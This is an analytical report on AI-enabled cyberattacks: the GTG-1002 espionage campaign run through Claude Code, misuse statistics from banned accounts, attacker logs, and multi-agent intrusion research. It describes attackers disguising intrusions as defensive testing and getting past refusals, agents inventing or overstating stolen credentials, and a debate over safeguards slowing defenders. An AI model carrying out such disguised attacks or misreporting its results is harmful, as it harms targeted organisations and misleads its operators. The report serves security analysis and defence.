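The attacker in the OALABS case gave Claude targets and vague instructions and left most of the work to it. A few months earlier, a far more organised group had built a system around Claude Code that worked on break-ins for hours at a time and then waited for a person's approval. Anthropic detected this campaign in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it on 13 November. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002.

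The group tried to get into about thirty organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic says the group succeeded in a handful of cases. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous abilities in models, testified about the campaign at a congressional hearing in December 2025. According to his statement in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Anthropic noticed the group within two weeks of its first confirmed attack. The company then spent ten days investigating, banning accounts and notifying the organisations affected.

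### The division of work

A person started each operation by entering a target. Claude split the attack into small technical tasks for other Claude agents, while software the group had written tracked progress and moved the operation from one phase to the next. Several operations could run at once. This was a multi-agent system, unlike the single agent that wrote VoidLink.

The agents mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, collected credentials inside the network, searched databases and sorted what they found by its value to an intelligence service. They also documented every phase so that someone else could take over an operation. Anthropic has some evidence that the group eventually passed its access on to other teams.

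People mainly stepped in at three points. They approved the move from mapping a target to breaking in, they authorised the use of stolen credentials to go further into the network, and they decided which data to take and keep. In its shorter summary of the case, Anthropic estimates that people made four to six important decisions per operation. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the operator spent only two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. In another, Claude spent two to six hours on a database and the operator five to twenty minutes.

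The approvals left a good deal to the agents. By the time a person approved a break-in, Claude had already written an exploit and tested whether it would work on the target. Inside the network, the agents chose which systems to try and needed a person's authorisation only for particularly sensitive ones. In the database example, Claude had downloaded the results before the operator approved what to take, so that decision may have been mainly about what to keep. The practice may have varied, though. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, a later analysis by Anthropic staff, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) write that a person directed the final download to the attackers' own machine.

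### What "80 to 90 percent" covers

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work on its own. It bases this on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity. At the busiest times, the agents made several requests per second, which is too fast for a person to direct them one by one. (The summary originally gave a rate of thousands per second, which Anthropic corrected the next day.)

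The pace is good evidence that nobody approved each command, but it can't establish a precise percentage. Anthropic doesn't explain what it counted. The full report gives a share of tactical operations, the summary a share of the whole campaign, and Graham's testimony a share of tasks. A share of tasks can be very different from a share of working hours. Anthropic also saw only what the group did with Claude. If people spent days studying victims or checking stolen passwords with other software, the estimate probably leaves out that time.

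Building the framework also took a lot of human work. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called it "the hardest part of this entire system" in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The 80 to 90 percent figure therefore applies to running an operation after the framework was built.

Klein and Graham both estimate that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. Like VoidLink's 30 weeks, this is a comparison with a hypothetical team, although this estimate came from people who investigate attacks professionally.

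### Combining existing tools

The campaign mainly involved combining and using existing attack tools. The agents worked mostly with open-source programs that legitimate security testers also use, such as network scanners and password crackers. The group connected these programs to Claude through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to other software. Anthropic describes the group's own development work as focused on "integration rather than novel capabilities".

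Claude researched weaknesses in the targets' systems and wrote exploits for them, but Graham testified that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. According to Klein, people built the largest new piece of software in the case. The campaign is therefore weak evidence about whether agents can build a large attack tool, but much better evidence that they can operate existing ones against real organisations.

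Guru and colleagues later compared GTG-1002 with others among 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. GTG-1002 had used 30 techniques. Dozens of users whom Anthropic rated as medium-risk had used about as many, and several low-risk users had used more. Yet GTG-1002 received the highest possible risk score, 100. Guru and colleagues attribute the score to how the group connected the steps. Its agents used access keys found at one stage in the next and adjusted when they came across unexpected systems, which someone who asks a model for thirty separate scripts would still have to do themselves.

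The score is weak support for this explanation. Anthropic designed it, and it adds up points for things like the attacker's intent and skill, the product they used, and the harm they did or could have done. None of its three parts directly measures how well an attacker connects steps, and a state-backed group that broke into government agencies would probably have scored high anyway. The technique counts are more useful because they show that a list of the methods used isn't enough to recognise a campaign like this.

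### Invented and exaggerated results

Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

These errors may also have prevented some break-ins. SC Media calculates a success rate of roughly 10 to 17 percent, or three to five organisations, and thinks either good defences or the AI's limits could explain it. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, a commentary on the University of Melbourne's website, raises the possibility that Claude's false claims of success were the reason. That could have happened if an agent reported success and stopped looking for a real way in.

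But it's hard to know whether the success rate was low. Anthropic gives no figure for human teams attacking similar targets, and it banned the accounts within weeks, which may have cut some attempts short. Each attempt also took little of an operator's time, so the group could tolerate many failures.

An agent can catch some of these errors itself. If it tries an invented password, the login fails. It is harder to test whether a document is really secret. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), who studied how to detect attacks by AI agents, think that made-up results are quickly becoming less of a problem. They point to the open-source project Curl, which now receives more reports of real flaws than it did before AI, although many of the reports are AI-generated. This trend would help anyone who relies on agents, including attackers, but finding flaws in published code is quite different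 from working inside an unfamiliar network.

### The dispute over the evidence

Anthropic's 2025 report didn't include indicators of compromise, which security companies often publish with reports like this. These are traces of an attack, such as server addresses or the digital fingerprints of files, that other organisations can look for in their own networks. The report also didn't name the victims or the open-source tools.

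Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic's report gave defenders nothing to act on and that existing products could already detect the techniques it described. The Stack quotes a specialist known as djnn, who objected that little of the information was verifiable. The article contrasts the report with one that the security company Volexity had published a month earlier about another group with suspected links to China. Volexity's report did include indicators. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks. But she noted that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated, how often people had to intervene or how reliable the results were.

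Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others with which it has agreements. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that other leading AI developers were among the recipients. Sharing the indicators may have helped those organisations protect themselves, but everyone else still had to rely on Anthropic's account of what happened. It also doesn't answer Easterly's questions about the Claude sessions, because a list of server addresses would not show how often a person had to correct the agents.

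Some critics doubted Anthropic's entire account. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of scaring people with dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in how governments regulate AI, which is a good reason to want outside evidence but doesn't make its account false. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group refuses to believe that attackers can get models to do things that nobody else can. The OALABS logs, which didn't come from Anthropic, have since weakened that objection because they show a much less skilled attacker also getting Claude's help. They make Anthropic's account more plausible, but they come from a different campaign and can't confirm its details.

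The attribution to China is also difficult to check. The November report gave no reasons for it, but Klein and Graham later gave several. They said the group hid its location with equipment like that of known Chinese groups, behaved like them in some ways, and chose targets that matched Chinese state interests. The operators also kept Chinese office hours, with lunch breaks, and took national holidays off. Working hours are some evidence of where people are, but weaker evidence of who employs them, and a careful group could fake them. The technical evidence may be stronger, but Anthropic hasn't published it.

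Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it strange that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could use a private one, and suggested that they wanted people to notice. Graham thinks the hackers probably chose Claude simply because it was good at coding and at working as an agent. They also tried hard to hide, which fits poorly with wanting to be noticed.

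Anthropic has since changed its practice by including indicators of compromise in its September 2026 threat report, which security experts have largely applauded, according to *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026). But that report covers later operations, so it doesn't make the 2025 campaign any easier to verify.

### Which decisions stayed with people, and why

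People alone set the aim and chose the target organisations. They hid the aim from the agents by presenting the work as defensive security testing. They settled the broad plan when they built the framework, and Claude worked out the steps within each phase. Claude designed and ran the exploits, but a person decided when a real break-in could begin.

Graham testified that the attack "still fundamentally required a human operator" and that the models asked for approval before moving on. But an agent that asks for approval may be able to continue without it, and in Claude Code this depends on a setting. People had built the framework used in the attack and could decide where it stopped. Neither Graham nor Klein mentions whether the group ever tried to run it without the stops, which would be the most direct test of whether it needed an operator.

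The human operators probably had different reasons for keeping different decisions. In September 2025, reviewing Claude's findings before a break-in was close to a technical need, because an agent that acts on invented results wastes time and may alert the victim. Giving a person the final say over the data looks more like a choice. A spying organisation has political and practical reasons to control what it steals, even if its agents never make mistakes. The same is true of choosing targets. Claude could easily have listed chemical companies, but a state has its own reasons for deciding whom to spy on.

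Later evidence supports this reading. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, could complete a simulated 32-step break-in without human help. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that the simulated networks were small and weakly defended, but at least in that setting, the models no longer needed human approvals.

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every type of attacker the company investigated, from state services to individuals. In these operations, people still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data, even where agents did most of the work in between.

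## What misuse records show about commercial coding models

Most people who misuse Claude for hacking attempt something simpler than GTG-1002's campaign. Of the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, more than two thirds used the model to develop attack tools, and very few used it to work inside a victim's network. So there is plenty of evidence that attackers build tools with commercial models, but less about how good the tools are, because providers often don't see what happens after a request. Logs from attackers' computers and investigations of break-ins provide some of that information.

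### The 832 banned accounts

Anthropic banned these accounts between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity, after automated checks or its investigators identified them. It banned others for the same reason in that period, but Guru and colleagues chose only the accounts with enough detail to match the activity to MITRE ATT&CK techniques. They summarised what each user had done and extracted the techniques from the summaries, which gave 13,873 observations.

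Each account received a risk score out of 100. Up to 35 points were for the threat the user posed, including their intent and technical skill, up to 35 for how much the model could contribute to the harm, and up to 30 for the actual or possible consequences. Claude graded users' skill from their prompts and use of tools.

In total, 574 users, or 69 percent, sought help with developing capabilities, ATT&CK's term for making the things an attack needs. Of these, 560 sought help with malware. Nearly two thirds of all users wanted to make malicious code harder to recognise. Only 54, or 6.5 percent, used Claude for lateral movement, which means going from one computer to others in the same network.

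This suggests that attackers rely on AI more for preparing attacks than for carrying them out. But the 6.5 percent is a share of all the accounts, including those of people who never broke into anything and so had no network to move through. Anthropic doesn't say how many users broke into a network, but if only 100 did, more than half of them used Claude to move through it.

The 54 users had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Guru and colleagues call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk user. This may be partly a result of how they built the score, since they say lateral movement is one of the activities with the highest risk weight.

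Four in five users in the misuse records had misused Claude Code. Those who had only the chat window received similar risk scores, even though the scoring method gives more points for using a coding agent. An attacker therefore doesn't seem to need an agent to get a high score, although Anthropic may have noticed chat users mainly when they asked for something serious.

The share of users with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33 to 56 percent between the first and second halves of the year. The techniques changed less. Developing capabilities became 12 percent less common, while searching for user accounts on a victim's systems became 8.9 percent more common. Guru and colleagues conclude that more people with low or moderate skill were using Claude in live operations. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Better models may also explain part of it. The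 score depends partly on how much the model could contribute, so the same request could have scored higher in early 2026 than a year before.

### What a sample of caught users leaves out

Guru and colleagues also write that the number of attackers using AI is growing. That may well be true, but percentages within a group of banned accounts can't show it. A provider that improves its detection will ban more accounts even if the number of attackers stays the same. One attacker can also have several accounts.

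Like the known cases of AI-written malware, the sample probably includes more careless attackers than careful ones. It also overrepresents heavy users of Claude, because an account with only a few suspicious requests would rarely contain enough detail to be included. The median user in the sample had used 16 techniques, and a typical banned user may have used fewer.

Attackers can also split their work between several products. Someone might write malware with Claude, run it by hand and ask another company's model for help when it fails. Anthropic would see only the first part and count the person among those who use AI for preparation. Anthropic may never learn whether the malware worked unless investigators find a victim or the user tells Claude.

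### Logs from attackers' computers

Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, draws on many session logs, like those in the OALABS case, that Talos collected from people it considers malicious or suspicious. Talos often recovered the resulting programs too, so its researchers could see more of what the attackers achieved.

One novice wanted software for a denial-of-service attack, in which many machines send so much traffic to a target that it stops working. The novice apparently controlled almost 2,000 Android TVs. They knew what the software should do, but their questions showed little understanding of how it worked. The model built a basic version but later began objecting to repairs, probably because so many machines were connecting, and the novice had to argue for every fix. They could not repair or improve the tool alone.

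The operators of a framework called Hephaestus were much more skilled. They had defined more than a dozen specialised agents and written 15 playbooks for different stages of an attack. Once started, the system could run an operation on its own, from gathering information to securing lasting access. Talos found that the operators had used it in several campaigns over a few months and broken into a number of systems, mainly in Southeast Asia. Security testers use similar software with permission, and Talos cautions that it often can't tell from such records whether someone was working for a client. Hephaestus is good evidence of what experts can build with current models, whether or not its operators had permission.

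Most of the other cases fall in between. A French-speaking operator used AI to turn published exploit code into a program that collected passwords and access keys from websites. Its target list had 9,180 entries, but the stolen files Talos found came from only 54 targets. Some of the program's features did not work as described. Another user had a model write a password-guessing program, which tried about 1.9 million passwords without a successful login. In both cases the model produced software that ran, but that is a much lower standard than achieving the attacker's goal.

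An attacker's computer can hold both AI sessions and attack tools without any evidence that the AI built the tools. Talos investigated someone who had secretly installed cryptocurrency-mining software on other people's machines. This person used AI across their servers, but nothing in the recovered conversations links the AI to the mining software. An investigator with fewer records might have assumed that the AI wrote that software.

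Talos can't estimate from these logs how often attackers prefer commercial products to private models, because it found the logs partly by looking for traces that commercial coding agents leave behind. The collection also leaves out anyone who used a model without saving logs.

### Attacks on governments and companies

Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* (May 2026) describes two campaigns in Latin America in which agents worked inside real organisations. In the first, a Spanish-speaking attacker or group used Claude to break into six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. The attackers had left exposed a server containing their conversations with the agent. The second campaign, which Trend Micro discovered in April 2026, targeted Brazilian financial organisations. Its operators appear to speak Portuguese, and Trend Micro could not identify the model they used.

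In both campaigns, agents wrote small programs as needed, for example to map a network or exploit a weakness. Both groups also used several well-known open-source tools, so their agents combined new and existing software, as GTG-1002's agents had. Trend Micro nevertheless presents the new programs as an alternative to ready-made hacking tools. The attackers also developed some larger tools. The operators in Brazil produced at least nine versions of one, and comments in its code suggest that AI helped write it.

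The attackers in Mexico supervised the agent closely and interrupted it when it went in the wrong direction. The agent kept written notes on each victim so it could resume unfinished work. This arrangement required more human attention than GTG-1002's, but less preparation.

Some attacks in these campaigns failed because the agent found no way to get from the first computer to the rest of the network. Trend Micro attributes this to the victims' good security. It doesn't say how many organisations the attackers tried, so the success rate is unknown. But the failures suggest that the agents depended on finding weaknesses that the owners could have fixed.

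The two groups used such similar methods that Trend Micro first suspected a connection, then decided to treat them as separate. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also tracks two groups of attacks in Latin America that rely on AI, one of them against Brazilian finance, and found that they shared some of the servers that relayed their traffic. If these are the same campaigns that Trend Micro described, the two groups may be connected after all, which would make their similar methods weaker evidence that many attackers have arrived at the same method independently.

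### Google's reports

Every few months, Google Threat Intelligence Group publishes a report on attackers' use of AI. Its February 2026 report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, described state-backed groups using Google's Gemini model to debug code, research known flaws and develop malware. One Chinese group used Gemini several days a week. The researchers had not seen breakthrough capabilities among such groups, but by September they were describing agents that planned and carried out much of an attack.

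In the September report's main example, an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used them to steal credentials from others. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* reports that the attacker stole thousands of credentials. The attacker combined a coding chatbot with a prompt and a set of instructions for agents, and the agents then fixed technical problems without an operator. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, the attacker was a group called TeamPCP, which planned, built and ran the campaign in less than six hours.

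The six-hour figure probably leaves out some of the work. The attacker was already inside the cloud systems when the agents started, and the agents followed instructions that someone had prepared in advance. TeamPCP had also been attacking software suppliers since March and had written several other malicious programs, so this case doesn't show what a newcomer could do in the same time.

In November, Google reported finding a system called exploit_agent on an exposed server. Its agents used newly published security updates to write exploits for the flaws those updates fixed, then ran the exploits without waiting for a person. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes this as an attack without human involvement at any stage. Otto also quotes Google, whose narrower wording covers the discovery and exploitation of flaws. People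 had still built the system and given it its purpose. The stolen data suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites, but it isn't clear whether an operator had selected them.

The amount of attack code that AI produces can be misleading. After developers fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language for websites, on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and Google thinks AI probably wrote many of them. Google counted 22 previously unknown flaws that attackers exploited in August, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. This count is more worrying because it measures successful exploitation, but it doesn't show how many of the flaws AI found.

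### Does skill still matter?

Guru and colleagues found that technical skill was a weak predictor of risk. When they removed the points for skill from the risk score, the correlation between skill and the remaining score was 0.28, so differences in skill account for only about 8 percent of the variation in that score. Cisco Talos, however, concluded that an attacker's skill largely determines how much they can achieve with AI.

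These findings can both be true because they concern different outcomes. The rest of Anthropic's score depended on factors such as the user's intent, the model's potential contribution and the possible harm. Talos looked at whether people ended up with a good tool and could maintain it. Suppose a beginner tells an agent to break into a hospital, while an expert spends a month perfecting a program that attacks one type of server. The beginner could receive the higher risk score because of the target and the live attack, even if the agent fails and the expert has the better tool.

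Both findings also have weaknesses. Claude judged skill from what people typed, so an expert who had learned to give short instructions might have looked like a beginner. Such errors tend to make a correlation look weaker than it is. The choice of accounts may have had a similar effect, because a beginner who did nothing remarkable was less likely to be in the sample. Guru and colleagues add that leaving skill out barely changes the ranking of the 832 accounts, but this mostly shows that skill had little influence on the total, since it was only one part of a 35-point component.

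Talos gives no figures for the effect of skill, and it judged people's skill from the same records that contained their results. This risks circular reasoning, as did the first assessment of VoidLink's developer. The novice's questions about the denial-of-service tool are stronger evidence because they show a lack of understanding independently of the program's quality.

Providers shouldn't ignore an account just because its owner seems inexperienced. Talos's finding matters more to potential victims, because an attacker who can't repair their tools is easier to stop.

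Attackers' skill may matter less if experts share the tools they build. Guru and colleagues expect scaffolding to become the main difference between dangerous attackers and others, but attackers can now download it. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) lists several open-source frameworks that security testers use and that Google has also seen in break-ins. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using one of them, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, health care and other sectors. These frameworks can find and exploit simple weaknesses and adjust to a target's responses. They also leave many traces, so someone who uses them without understanding them may be easy to detect.

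### How providers limit misuse

According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic's most capable models have checks that block requests for prohibited activities, such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, as they come in. Many other requests could come from either an attacker or a defender, and security professionals can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to keep using its models for such work. Anthropic has also used what it learned from the banned accounts to update its detection systems.

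Anthropic has restricted access to its strongest models more tightly. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, to use in securing their software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), judged the model to be about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but found its practical advantage in discovering them unclear. The restriction gave defenders only a little time, because on 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*).

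In the cases that became public, safeguards often failed to stop the attacker. These cases probably make safeguards look worse than they are, because someone who gives up after a refusal leaves no victim or folder of attack tools. The records also include partial successes. Claude frequently refused requests from the attackers in Mexico, and Google reports that Gemini did not comply when the Chinese group tried to create capabilities that broke its rules. In the denial-of-service case, the model's objections came after it had built the basic tool, but they still made the tool harder to improve.

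Google and Anthropic also close accounts, but this works less well when the attacker is using someone else's. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports Google's finding that criminal demand for stolen AI accounts is growing and that prices more than doubled in 2026. In one break-in, the attacker used a victim's cloud account to set up AI services at the victim's expense. The attacker in the OALABS case also used stolen copies of Claude. Prices may have risen because account checks are making access harder to get, or simply because more criminals want it.

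Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent.

The removal therefore lowered the model's score by about a tenth, but the new version still scored far higher than the old one. This is probably because much of hacking requires the same abilities as ordinary programming, such as reading unfamiliar code and working out why something failed. A developer can't remove those abilities without making the model worse at its main job. But unlike checks on accounts or requests, the removal still has some effect after the developer has published the model and can no longer see who uses it.

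### The cost to defenders

Safeguards also hinder people who protect computer systems. An analyst who finds malware on a company server may need a model to explain what it does, and a security tester may need an exploit to check whether a repair worked. A model can have trouble telling these people from attackers based on the request alone. Talos saw models ask for proof of permission before testing a company's systems. This is reasonable, but it slows down people who have permission and can't easily prove it.

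In *Sorry, I can't help with that* (2026), David Bianco of Cisco Talos argues that defenders risk losing their advantage over attackers unless they can adjust a model's safeguards themselves. This is a fair concern during an attack, when a refusal delays the defender and the attacker may already be using a model without such limits. But criminals could steal accounts from a company that can relax the safeguards, and those accounts would be more useful to them than ordinary ones.

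Verification programmes deal with part of this problem by checking the person once instead of judging every request separately. They probably suit an established security company better than a volunteer who maintains open-source software, or a small business that only needs help on the day of a break-in. No good public figures exist on how often safeguards delay defenders or how much damage results, so it is hard to weigh this harm against the attacks the safeguards prevent.

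### Open-weight models as an alternative

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run it without the developer's checks. No provider can then close an attacker's account or read the requests.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the model's release date as 16 July 2026, with publication of the weights planned for later that month. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block exploit development or attacks. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the model did not get as far as the leading American models in a simulated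 attack on a company network. Older CAISI test results also show a gap, but its size depends on the test.

| Test | Best commercial result | Best open-weight result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-Bench, exploiting known flaws (older results) | 66.7 percent (Claude Opus 4) | 50.5 percent (Kimi K2 Thinking) |
| Cybench, capture-the-flag exercises (older results) | 73.5 percent (GPT-5) | 49.5 percent (OpenAI's gpt-oss) |
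| Simulated network attack (2026) | 28.5 steps on average (leading American models) | 17 steps on average (Kimi K3) |

On Cybench, gpt-oss did slightly better than Claude Opus 4, which scored 46.9 percent, so even then the best open-weight model was ahead of at least one commercial model. In the simulated network, the number of steps probably understates the gap, because later steps take longer and need more specialised knowledge.

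The gap may have narrowed since the summer. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) ranks it first among open-weight models on a general index of AI progress. It also scored much higher than Kimi K3 on Moonshot's hacking test, which suggests that Kimi K3's results understate what an attacker can now run privately. But a hacking test and a simulated network measure different things, and commercial models have also improved since July.

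An attacker doesn't always need the best model. The two institutes judged Kimi K3 capable of attacking small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone had directed it and given it access to the network. Talos describes a Spanish-speaking attacker who switched to an uncensored model after a commercial one refused to help. The agent then found and exploited flaws in small Telegram apps, and copied a database with more than 1,300 users from one of them. Talos doesn't name the uncensored model, but such models are usually modified versions of open-weight ones.

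Some attackers use both commercial and local models. Markovic reports that exploit_agent was connected to several leading commercial models and to others running locally. An attacker could use commercial models for the hardest tasks and local ones for whatever a provider would refuse or notice, but it isn't known how exploit_agent's developers divided the work. If attackers commonly split work this way, a provider's records may show even less of an attack than they do now.

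## Multi-agent systems in test networks

GTG-1002 and the operators of Hephaestus both used several agents to break into real systems. Neither case shows whether dividing the work helped, because nobody ran the same attacks with a single agent. Researchers can make that comparison on prepared targets, where they can also see exactly where an attack went wrong.

### Why divide the work

An attack on a network takes many steps, and each one produces text, such as lists of computers, error messages and file contents. A single agent keeps its notes on this in its prompt, as *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026) points out, so a long attack can exceed its context window. The agent may then lose a password or forget that it has already tried an approach.

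A team of agents can share this load. One agent might read 500 lines of output and pass on the two that matter, so the agent planning the next step never sees the rest. A shared record outside the context windows can keep findings for as long as the job lasts. A separate agent can also check a result without reading the reasoning behind it, so it is less likely to accept a wrong idea just because earlier work depends on it.

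But every agent needs its own instructions and some background, and each handover can leave out a detail that matters later. A team still has these drawbacks but brings little benefit when a task fits easily into one context window or is hard to divide, as when Carlini's sixteen agents all fixed the same bug. And if the checking agent runs on the same model as the others, it may miss the same mistakes they do.

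### Five roles against a single agent

In *When LLMs Team Up*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe CAESAR, a team of agents that they compared with single agents in May 2026. A Detective examines the target and collects evidence. A Strategist uses the evidence to identify possible ways in, and a General chooses one and plans it. Executors that specialise in different kinds of task carry out the plan, and a Validator checks the results.

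The General chooses the option with the highest score U:

U = w₁p − w₂c(tokens) − w₃c(time) − w₄c(risk)

Here p is the estimated chance of success, and the c terms are the expected number of tokens used (the units of text a model processes), time taken and risk of detection. The weights w determine how much each of these counts.

The team discards its working notes after each round, except for entries the Validator accepts into a permanent knowledge base. An entry scores higher if repeating the action gives the same result, if the entry agrees with earlier ones, and if it contributed to the outcome. Only the Validator can write to the knowledge base, so a guess shouldn't become an accepted fact just because an agent wrote it down.

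Qi and colleagues tested agents on 25 challenges from a 2021 capture-the-flag contest, not on a network, and nobody defended the targets. They ran each challenge five times with each of four models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1. The contest's organisers had set the goals. The researchers supplied the tools, although some challenges also required the agents to write a working exploit.

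With GPT-5, the team succeeded in about 45 percent of its runs and the single agent in about 10 percent. The team's success rate was 28 to 40 percentage points higher in each of the five challenge categories. The team was also faster. On challenges that require working out what a program does without its source code, it took 23 to 30 minutes each, compared with 54 to 65 for the single agent.

The comparison favoured the team, though, because the single agent couldn't run commands itself. It wrote each command, and a person ran it and returned the output. This could explain much of the difference in time and, since each run was limited to one hour, some of the failures. Qi and colleagues justify this arrangement by saying that most current models can't run commands on their own, but coding agents had by then been doing so for more than a year.

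The team also kept its knowledge base from one run to the next, so it could learn from earlier attempts at the same challenge. On challenges without source code, it almost never succeeded in the first run but succeeded about 80 percent of the time by the fifth. On web challenges, its success rate rose from about 40 percent in the first run to about 80 percent in the second. The single agent averaged 0 percent on challenges without source code and 28 percent on web challenges, so the team was only a little better on its first attempt. Most of the team's advantage here probably came from the knowledge base rather than the five roles, and a single agent that kept notes might have gained nearly as much.

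The figures for the other three models have a more serious problem. On all 25 challenges, Gemini 2.5's performance score is exactly 5 points lower than GPT-5's, Grok-4's is exactly 6 points higher and DeepSeek-R1's is exactly 4 points lower. The running times also differ by almost exactly the same proportions on every challenge. Separate measurements would practically never produce this pattern. The success rates don't follow it, but for one challenge the text reports a perfect success rate for Grok-4 while the table reports 60 percent. Qi and colleagues argue that the gain must come from coordination because it appears with all four models, but this argument holds only if the four sets of results are independent.

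The study measures success, time and each role's performance, but not money or tokens used, so it can't show whether the team was worth its extra cost.

### Separating plans from commands

Results from an earlier system called Incalmo suggest that how a system divides the work may matter more than how many agents it has. As *ALIoTh* (Pironti, Arena and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, a language model chooses broad actions, and specialised agents turn them into commands and carry them out. On ten prepared networks, smaller models with Incalmo fully succeeded in up to half of the cases and did better than larger models without it. Incalmo's developers had supplied the actions, so the result is evidence about using tools, not building them.

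Researchers use the labels "single-agent" and "multi-agent" loosely. Pironti and colleagues, for example, classify Incalmo as single-agent reasoning even though it contains several agents. Their own design tests networks of smart devices, working from a list of devices that the client supplies. It has a planner that never runs tools, executors for different phases of an attack, and a report that all the agents can read. In all these systems, people decided beforehand which agents to include and how they would communicate, whereas nobody planned the cooperation among OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face intrusion.

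### Where the agents failed

*Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues, 2026) examines a three-part system in a simulated company network. An orchestrator plans, an executor runs commands, and a validator decides whether a step has worked and whether to continue, retry or stop. The same model acts as orchestrator and validator, and after each task it adds what it has learned to a knowledge base.

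The network had several sections, with workstations, servers and some insecure settings, and nobody defended it. The agents started inside it, either on an ordinary workstation or with administrator rights on a server, and had to reach protected data. The researchers set this goal but varied who worked out the steps. A human expert supplied them in one mode, and the model worked them out from the goal in another. In the fully autonomous mode, the model also had to find out what was on the network. The agents had no fixed list of tools. They wrote short scripts as they went and used some existing attack programs.

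The main comparison covers OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. For each combination of model, scenario and mode, Lohrasbi and colleagues analysed only the run that got furthest, so the study gives no success rates. It also has no comparison with a single agent, and it reports tokens, time and retries only relative to the other models, not as a price per attack. Even in these best runs, no agent that started on the server with the expert's ten steps got past the seventh.

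Five other language models read the full log of each run and chose the main cause of its difficulties. For each of the 23 runs in the main comparison, the table counts the cause that most of these models chose.

| Failure | Example | Main cause | Joint main cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong plan | Relying on a password that the agent doesn't have | 11 runs | 4 runs |
| Badly executed action | A sound plan, but a faulty command | 6 runs | 2 runs |
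| Poor recovery | Keeping a false assumption after a failure | 2 runs | 1 run |
| Fault in the validator or other scaffolding | Stopping without a way to recover | None | 1 run |
| Misread result or lost context | A wrong belief about what has already worked | None | None |

The last row understates how often results were misread, because each judge could name only one main cause. In 124 of the 145 judgments, the judges also reported that the validator or another part of the scaffolding had contributed to the problem. Some validators, for example, assumed that a program worked because it had started. In a separate check, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how cautious the validators' explanations were. Explanations of failures scored 0.92 out of 1, and explanations of successes only 0.70.

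A shared record can become harmful if the validator marks failed actions as successful. Agents then treat the false success as a fact in later steps, and an agent with no other information has little reason to question it. CAESAR's rule that an action must give the same result when repeated would catch some of these errors, but it would miss cases where an action reliably starts a program that doesn't work.

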